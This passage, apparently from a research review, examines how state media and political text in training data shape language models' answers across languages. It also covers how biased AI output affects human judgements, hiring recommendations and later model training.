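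The experiment is good evidence that scripted text can push a model in this direction, but it doesn't measure how far such text has pushed commercial models. All the documents in the first set were scripted, whereas 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match state-coordinated text. The scripted articles also came last in training, and recent training material tends to have more influence. A closer test would train one model on the Chinese part of CulturaX as it is and another on the same data without the matching documents.

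The published error bars account for variation from the choice of questions but not between training runs. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave the same overall pattern, so the result is less likely to be a fluke of one run.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. The team then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing its original language.

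They picked the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. Among these, some answers were clearly more favourable in Chinese and others clearly less.

A larger version of the test used 828 questions about six countries, with AI models judging the answers. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States.

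Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the fifth study used real ones. It took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models tested again gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese, so the difference affects questions people actually ask. Such questions are uncommon, however. The team estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics, and about half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay.

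### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It covered countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Turkey, Vietnam and Sweden. Each country's media probably supply much of the political text in its language. The team put roughly 134 questions about each country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

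Asking in a country's own language was generally more likely to produce the favourable answer where the press was less free. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in English and the local language, while the GPT models' answers were sometimes more critical in the local language. The results were similar with other measures of media freedom and with Spanish in place of English. They also held with Chinese in place of English for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. Questions about individual leaders produced much smaller differences between languages than questions about countries and institutions.

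This is an association across 37 countries, and many other things vary with press freedom. All six countries in the freest category are Nordic or Baltic, so another feature they share could account for part of the result. The researchers also didn't measure how much state-controlled text the training data contains in each language.

They found some support for the general mechanism in vaccine schedules, a very different kind of official text. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccines. The models mostly gave the American schedule. But where a country's schedule differs from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local version if most speakers of the language live in that country. A government can therefore influence answers by publishing consistent text in a language that few other countries use, and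 this influence may help the person asking.

### Could something else explain the gap?

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English. Models showed no similar preference for Britain or the United States, so they aren't just more positive in Chinese, but patriotism among writers could still explain the result. The third study weakens that explanation somewhat, since scripted articles had more effect than other news on broadly similar topics, but both sets came from a state-controlled press. Political news from independent Chinese-language outlets abroad would have been a better comparison, because it would separate the effect of the language from that of the government.

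The sixth study also tests whether patriotism explains the results. If ordinary national pride were the cause, prompts in Swedish and Danish should also get more favourable answers about Sweden and Denmark, but the freest countries showed no such effect. People in countries with a controlled press may be prouder of their governments, or only the proud ones may publish. In the second case, censorship would still be the cause, but by keeping less favourable writing out of the data rather than by adding text written by the state.

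Post-training could also create a gap if developers use fewer Chinese examples or train a model to follow what they take to be local expectations. When Waight and colleagues translated their fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, all three sets of documents had a weaker effect. Ordinary Chinese post-training might therefore hide some of what a commercial model learned in pretraining. Researchers could compare the pretrained and finished versions of an open model in both languages to see when the gap appears. The team did not do this for the commercial models, whose pretrained versions aren't public.

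The AI judges are a smaller concern in the Chinese audit, because correcting their verdicts with a sample of human labels barely changed the estimates. In the 37-country study, when GPT-4o judged the Claude models, it gave similar results to Claude 3 Opus, but the human check didn't cover that study or the retraining experiment. The "almost 80%" figure for scripted news therefore depends on GPT-4o's judgement alone.

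Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence through training data best explains all six together. Their argument is reasonable for China, where they found the text in a public corpus, found signs of it in commercial models, and changed another model's answers by adding it to the training data. Nobody has shown how a commercial model's answers would differ if its developer had left the text out. Waight and colleagues list this as one of their two main limitations. The other is that their two collections capture only some of the state's direct influence on the media and almost none of its indirect influence.

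### Newer models

Most of the main audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test and the two language comparisons with models current in spring 2026. The newer models tended to favour China even more in Chinese, so better general ability had not removed the gap.

A gap between languages is also an incomplete measure of bias. *Cross-Model Audit*, part of the replication, gives the example of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that favours China so consistently in both languages that the gap is small. The replication therefore also compares models directly, using a Bradley-Terry scale. Each combination of model and language i gets a score sᵢ, chosen so that

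P(i gives a more favourable answer than j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

An entry with a score of 3 would beat one with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Of nine current models, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for favourability to China in both Chinese and English. Chinese regulation of its developer is at least as plausible an explanation as web data. A developer could also hide the gap without removing the influence, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers it.

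### State media from 136 countries

The Chinese case does not show how much state media there is in other languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state outlets from FineWeb and its multilingual successor. They separated government-controlled outlets from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC using State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control.

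In the English data, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures shows that the shift came mostly from the loss of independent pages, which fell from about 0.22% of all pages to 0.01%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this shift mainly to publishers blocking crawlers. Blocking protects a broadcaster's work, but it also leaves government-controlled outlets with a larger share of the state-media pages that remain.

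The trend also depends on how the database classifies outlets. The researchers applied its 2025 labels to every year, and that edition moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media is far more common in languages with little web text. The last column of this table multiplies the first two.

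| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

Outlets counted as "controlled" may be controlled by a government outside the country where people speak the language, so we can't tell from the table whose view dominates. State outlets supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages, whereas 1.64% of documents in CulturaX match state-coordinated text. The datasets and definitions differ, but Li and colleagues also identified articles by web address, which misses copies on other sites. Their figures for other languages may be too low for the same reason.

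These figures also measure only presence. Researchers could use them to improve on the 37-country study by testing whether the amount of controlled media in a language predicts how favourably models describe the government in that language.

### Political leaning in open models' data

State media is one of many sources of political content in training data. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that models pick up the political leanings of their training text, and that this affects how they detect hate speech and misinformation. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured those leanings in the training data of three open models.

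They drew random samples of English documents and had two AI models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also had another AI model record whether documents support or oppose eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. The stance of a dataset on a policy is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

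With 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents, the score is 0.2. The team measured the models' stances by asking them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, using many different wordings.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 0.91 |
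| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, answer pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones throughout the training data, and the imbalance is largest in the post-training data. The real imbalance may be greater, because in a test the classifiers correctly identified a smaller share of left-leaning news articles than of right-leaning ones. The pretrained version of Olmo 3 already had the same general leanings as the finished assistant, which suggests that post-training did not create them.

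The average correlation of 0.88 is high, but each correlation is based on only eight policies, and the one for Pythia isn't statistically significant. The stances of the pretraining sets also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's answers would probably correlate about as well with Pythia's data as with its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results show an association and don't show that changing the data would change the models.

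### Answers about Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, examined more recent commercial models. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. Half take a pro-Russian position and half a pro-Ukrainian one. He calculated

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements,

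which runs from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. It was closest to zero in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.

Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that the balance correlated with public opinion of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries) and with aid to Ukraine as a share of the economy (−0.71 across 41 donors). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38. He suggests that each side's wartime messages may have entered the training data in different languages, but he did not examine any training text.

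Models' poor language skills could produce some of the same pattern. A model that performs poorly in Sango may give both sides noncommittal scores, which moves the balance towards zero and makes the language look relatively pro-Russian. Chupilkin's use of automatic translation for the statements adds to this problem. Poor language skills can't easily explain the results for Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of web text. A simple check would be to include uncontroversial statements and see whether the models' answers are also less decisive in the languages closest to zero.

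### Training or live search: the Pravda network

State media can also reach a chatbot's reply through live web search. This possibility is central to the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, and some researchers suspect their main purpose is to feed AI systems.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. McKenzie Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, has argued that state-backed outlets often publish with the main aim of "infecting the AI models" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*).

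Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later that year. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed. They argued that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable sites have written nothing on the subject, which is called a data void. NewsGuard's figure of a third and the 5% found here could both be right, because the two tests used different questions. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was known to have spread, which makes a high rate more likely.

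Neither result shows that the network changed a model's weights. If a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it probably found that article in a search. To tell whether false claims came from search or training, a researcher could ask the same model the same questions with search on and off. If the claims disappear when search is off, they came from the search results. If they remain, the model probably learned them in training, though perhaps from another site with the same claim. Claims that first appeared after the model's training data ends are especially useful, because the model can repeat them only if it finds them in a search or the user supplies them.

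Li and colleagues demonstrated the search route directly. They gave four models state-media articles, then asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The models' weights did not change, but their answers moved towards the claims of the country whose articles they were given. The effect was strongest with articles that state outlets wrote in English, which mostly target foreign readers. Giving a model articles from every country with a claim made its answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

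Waight and colleagues describe no web search in their main audits, so the gap between Chinese and English answers presumably comes from the models themselves. A developer can stop a chatbot from citing the Pravda network by blocking its sites in search. The scripted phrases a model learned in training are harder to deal with, because most of the matching documents in CulturaX came from sites that no list of official outlets would include.

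## From biased output to effects on people

Girrbach and colleagues linked gender co-occurrence in LAION-400M to bias in models. Audits like theirs measure how models behave, but not how that behaviour affects people. Researchers study those effects in three ways. Some test what models decide about people, for example by having a chatbot rate job applications. Others run experiments on people who see or use biased output. A few look for changes in real-world outcomes, such as who gets an interview, but this evidence is the thinnest of the three.

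### Women's ages in online images and text

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) cover more of the chain than most studies do. They asked whether the web shows women as younger than men. They chose age because stereotypes about it, unlike most stereotypes, can be checked against true values. US census data show no clear difference between the ages of working women and working men.

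The team searched Google Images for 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and collected the top 100 pictures for each. Three paid coders labelled each face with a gender and one of seven age groups. On average, they placed women 0.37 of an age group younger than men. The groups are 6 to 20 years wide, so this gap doesn't convert exactly into years.

In pictures of celebrities whose ages are known, the age gap is 6.5 years on the film site IMDb, 5.4 in Google Images and 3.3 on Wikipedia. These gaps can't be the result of coders' mistakes, but they may partly reflect whom the entertainment industry hires.

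The census has no figures for age and gender together by occupation, so the researchers compared whole industries. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year they checked, while Google Images showed men as older. According to the paper's abstract, the age gap is starkest for occupations with higher status and earnings, but the correlations are only about 0.1, so status or pay explains about 1% of the variation between occupations.

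For text, the researchers used nine language models as a stand-in for the web pages used to train them. In GPT-2 Large, they placed each of the 3,495 words on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. The words' positions on the two scales correlated at 0.87. This is strong evidence of an association between gender and age in the model, but the team did not measure it in the training text itself.

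### What people believed after an image search

The team then ran an experiment with 459 people from a nationally representative US sample. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each, and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars before making the same estimates.

People who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger than the control group, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. That implies a gap of about 2.4 years, but the paper also reports a gap of 5.46 years between the two sets of uploads and doesn't reconcile the figures.

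A stricter comparison accounts for people's existing beliefs. In the control group, people who thought of a job as mostly female gave age estimates 2.15 years lower than those who thought of it as mostly male. Searching for images widened this gap by 0.84 years. The researchers randomly assigned people to the searches, but people chose their own pictures, so even this estimate may partly reflect differences between the people who chose different pictures.

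The abstract also reports an effect on hiring preferences, but the main text offers weaker evidence for it. People in the control group recommended older hires for jobs they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58 across 54 occupations). They had not searched for pictures of those jobs, so this result can't show that the pictures changed their preferences. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that online images strengthen gender stereotypes too.

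### Résumés written and rated by ChatGPT

In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people with female or male names in 54 occupations. The applicants it invented for female names were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those it invented for male names.

ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, by 0.04 points a year more for men than for women, which adds up to 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. A one-point difference could change who makes a shortlist if many applicants have nearly equal scores, but the team did not simulate shortlisting.

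ChatGPT was also rating work histories it had invented. Real applicants supply their own, so the missing 0.9 years of experience would matter mainly to someone who let ChatGPT fill in the details.

The study connects web images to people's beliefs, and separately documents a similar bias in language models. It can only assume that ChatGPT learned the bias from web data, because OpenAI's training data is secret and nobody retrained the model. It also assumes that the changed beliefs and scores affect real careers. One of the researchers told Walsh, writing for the University of California, that the misrepresentations "could be widening gaps in the labor market", but the study has no data on wages, promotions or hires to test this.

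### People who follow a biased recommendation

A person often makes the final decision about a job applicant, and employers and regulators hope that this person will catch a model's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States. Each had four minutes to read five invented résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Names and student societies indicated that two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

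The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They set the "moderate" level of bias to the average preference of three real language models that they had used to rank résumés. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that people chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias, as in the real models | 74% | 75% |
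| The same bias reversed | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Non-White candidates only | 0% | 9% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

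The experiment is strong evidence that a recommendation can change a close decision. It may overstate the effect on ordinary hiring, because the researchers had matched the candidates' qualifications and the participants had nothing to lose by following the AI. A recruiter might resist more when the AI prefers a clearly weaker candidate. The study didn't test whether people kept the bias once the recommendations stopped.

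### Whether people keep the bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured participants' judgements before showing them each AI answer. Participants looked at each group of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether it was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad.

An AI system that answered "sad" 65% of the time gradually shifted the answers of 50 participants in the same direction. On their own, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% on average while they worked with the AI, and to 61.4% by the last block of trials. Another 50 people, who saw other participants' answers instead of the AI's, showed no significant change (50.6% before and 51.5% during). The answers they saw were less biased than the AI's, which explains part of the difference.

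The effect was much smaller in a second task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised people's average overestimation from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

A third experiment used a real image generator, Stable Diffusion, which drew White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants picked the most likely financial manager from six faces. Before seeing any of the pictures, they chose the White man 32% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. They chose him significantly more often after seeing the pictures, while a control group that saw abstract patterns did not. The experiment had 100 participants and tested them soon after they saw the images.

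Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether people kept making an AI's mistakes after it was switched off. Participants judged whether invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells. The simulated AI was always wrong about samples with a 60/40 split. In an experiment with 198 people, unwarned participants misclassified 24–35% of these samples with the AI's help and 24–31% afterwards, without it. Among people warned that AI makes mistakes, the rates were 15–19% and 13–14%.

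The next experiment, with 243 people, included a group who never had AI help and made few or no errors. People who had used the AI without a warning still did significantly worse than this group after the AI was turned off. The benefit of the warning was less clear this time. The warned group no longer differed significantly from the group without AI, but it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

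*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reported three earlier experiments by the same researchers, which also found that people keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. However, the whole session in the 243-person experiment took about 13 minutes, so it can't show whether a doctor or recruiter would still make the error a month later.

In *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026), a Cornell University team gave people a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a political issue, such as standardised testing. Across experiments with 2,500 participants, people's attitudes moved towards that side, and telling them about the bias before or after writing made no difference. The results may differ from those for tissue samples because people can check a sample by looking at the cells again, but can't check an opinion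 that way. Chatbot answers that favour a government could persuade readers through the same mechanism, but Waight and colleagues measured only the answers, not their effect on readers.

### Four million real job applications

Researchers can rarely observe actual hiring. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the résumé experiment, called access to data on it "almost impossible" (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such data from one company, pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

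Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like a group of at least 50 of the client's current employees. The models recommended about 58% of applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest.

US regulators compare groups with the impact ratio,

r = (share of the group recommended) / (share of the most-recommended group recommended).

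A ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold.

Pooling results across jobs can hide unequal treatment. Suppose two jobs each get 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. The first job's model recommends 80% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White ones, and the second job's model recommends 30% and 60%. Both groups average 55%, so the pooled ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 1, but the ratio for the second job is 0.5.

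When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. The failing positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the real number of failing positions could be higher.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8% per position, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers compared this result with an earlier study of 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, in which rejections did look independent. But the résumés in that study were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so any consistent assessment, by people or by software, would reject some of them repeatedly.

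The study shows that unequal recommendations reach large numbers of real applicants, and that an average can hide them. But the claim that these tools "increase racial bias", made in the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), is too strong, because they didn't compare the employers' decisions with and without the software. The data also end at the recommendation and don't show who was hired. And because the models learned from games, the study provides no evidence about web training data.

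### When model output becomes training data

People publish much of what models write, and crawlers collect it to train later models, so a bias could grow with each round. Glickman and Sharot demonstrated one such round in the face experiment, where an AI system trained on human answers that were 53% "sad" answered "sad" 65% of the time. The increase depended on how inconsistent the training answers were. The system reproduced the same 3-point bias without enlarging it when the training answers were almost entirely correct, but answered "sad" every time when they were random apart from that bias.

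A simple model shows when a loop would run out of control. Let h be the bias in human writing, m the share of new training text that models wrote, and a the factor by which a model multiplies the bias it learned. If bₜ is the bias in the training data in round t, then

bₜ₊₁ = (1 − m)h + m·a·bₜ.

When m·a is below 1, the bias settles at (1 − m)h / (1 − m·a), where h is the bias in human-written text, m is the share of text that models write, and a is the factor by which each model multiplies the bias. If each model enlarges the bias by a fifth (a = 1.2), the bias settles about 7% above the human level when models write 24% of the text, and at five times the human level when they write 80%. If a = 1, the bias never rises above the human level, however much text models write. Seshadri and colleagues found that most of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification came from mismatched comparisons,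 so a may often be close to 1.

Languages with little human writing online are most exposed, because machine-generated text can make up a large share of their training data. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 on Wikipedia editions full of uncorrected machine translation. The volunteer who ran the Greenlandic edition found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost all of its articles, increasingly by pasting in machine translations. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Volunteers working in four African languages estimated that 40–60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

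Those percentages are editors' estimates, not the result of a systematic audit. Developers do train on Wikipedia, and for some small languages it is one of the few large sources of text, so faulty articles very probably enter training data. The rest of the loop is conjecture, because nobody has shown how much these articles worsened later translation systems, or how many new faulty articles those systems then produced. The fear that learners will pick up the errors and speakers will abandon the language is even more speculative. A researcher could test whether the faulty articles worsen translation by training two systems, one with the suspect articles and one with the same amount of text checked by speakers, and having speakers count the errors in each system's translations.

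### Frequency, severity and who is affected

An auditor who finds several biases has to decide which matter most. One way to set out the problem is

total harm = Σ (people in group g × chance of being affected × severity),

added up over all the groups. The first two quantities are measurable in principle. Severity is partly a moral judgement. Suppose a chatbot makes 10 million people slightly more likely to picture nurses as women, and a screening tool costs 1,000 people an interview. If the auditor treats one lost interview as 10,000 times as bad as one changed impression, the two harms are equal. At 1,000 times, the chatbot does ten times as much harm. It is therefore more informative to report the three quantities separately than to publish a total.

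A total also doesn't show how harm is distributed across groups. In the pymetrics data, equal recommendation rates at the failing positions would have advanced another 29,320 applications from Asian people and 11,513 from Black people, so Asian applicants lost more by that count. But 26% of Black people's applications went to failing positions, compared with 15% of Asian people's, so a Black applicant was more likely to encounter one. Some harms also occur without any model output, such as those to people whose documents, or images of their abuse, are in a dataset.

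Asking the public to rank biases helps only partly. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 everyday situations in which AI models made different choices depending on the race, gender or political views of the person they were told to act as. The researchers searched for such situations and kept those with a significant difference, so the total doesn't show how common these differences are.

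Five hundred people then compared pairs from 306 of the cases and chose which one more urgently needed review. They gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every member of a group chose the same thing. For race and gender, the size of the difference was barely correlated with their choices (0.04 and 0.06). A case in which all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one ranked 276th. The low stakes justify that ranking, but some participants also dismissed stereotypes because they believed them. One was shown that men called a child's caregiver more often than women did, and rejected the result because "Women are more attentive to children's needs for sure".

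A benchmark score leaves out most of what an auditor needs to know. The name-tag case would get a very high score on a test that measures only the gap between groups. Benchmarks also don't measure how strongly people respond, which varies widely. In the dots experiment, people's estimates shifted by about 8% of the algorithm's bias. In the résumé experiment, people's choices shifted by about as much as the moderately biased recommendations did. The tasks differed, since only the résumé participants saw the recommendation before deciding, but people also use commercial products in different ways. For a résumé screener, a more direct measure would be the interview rate for each group at each position, before and after the developer changes the training data.
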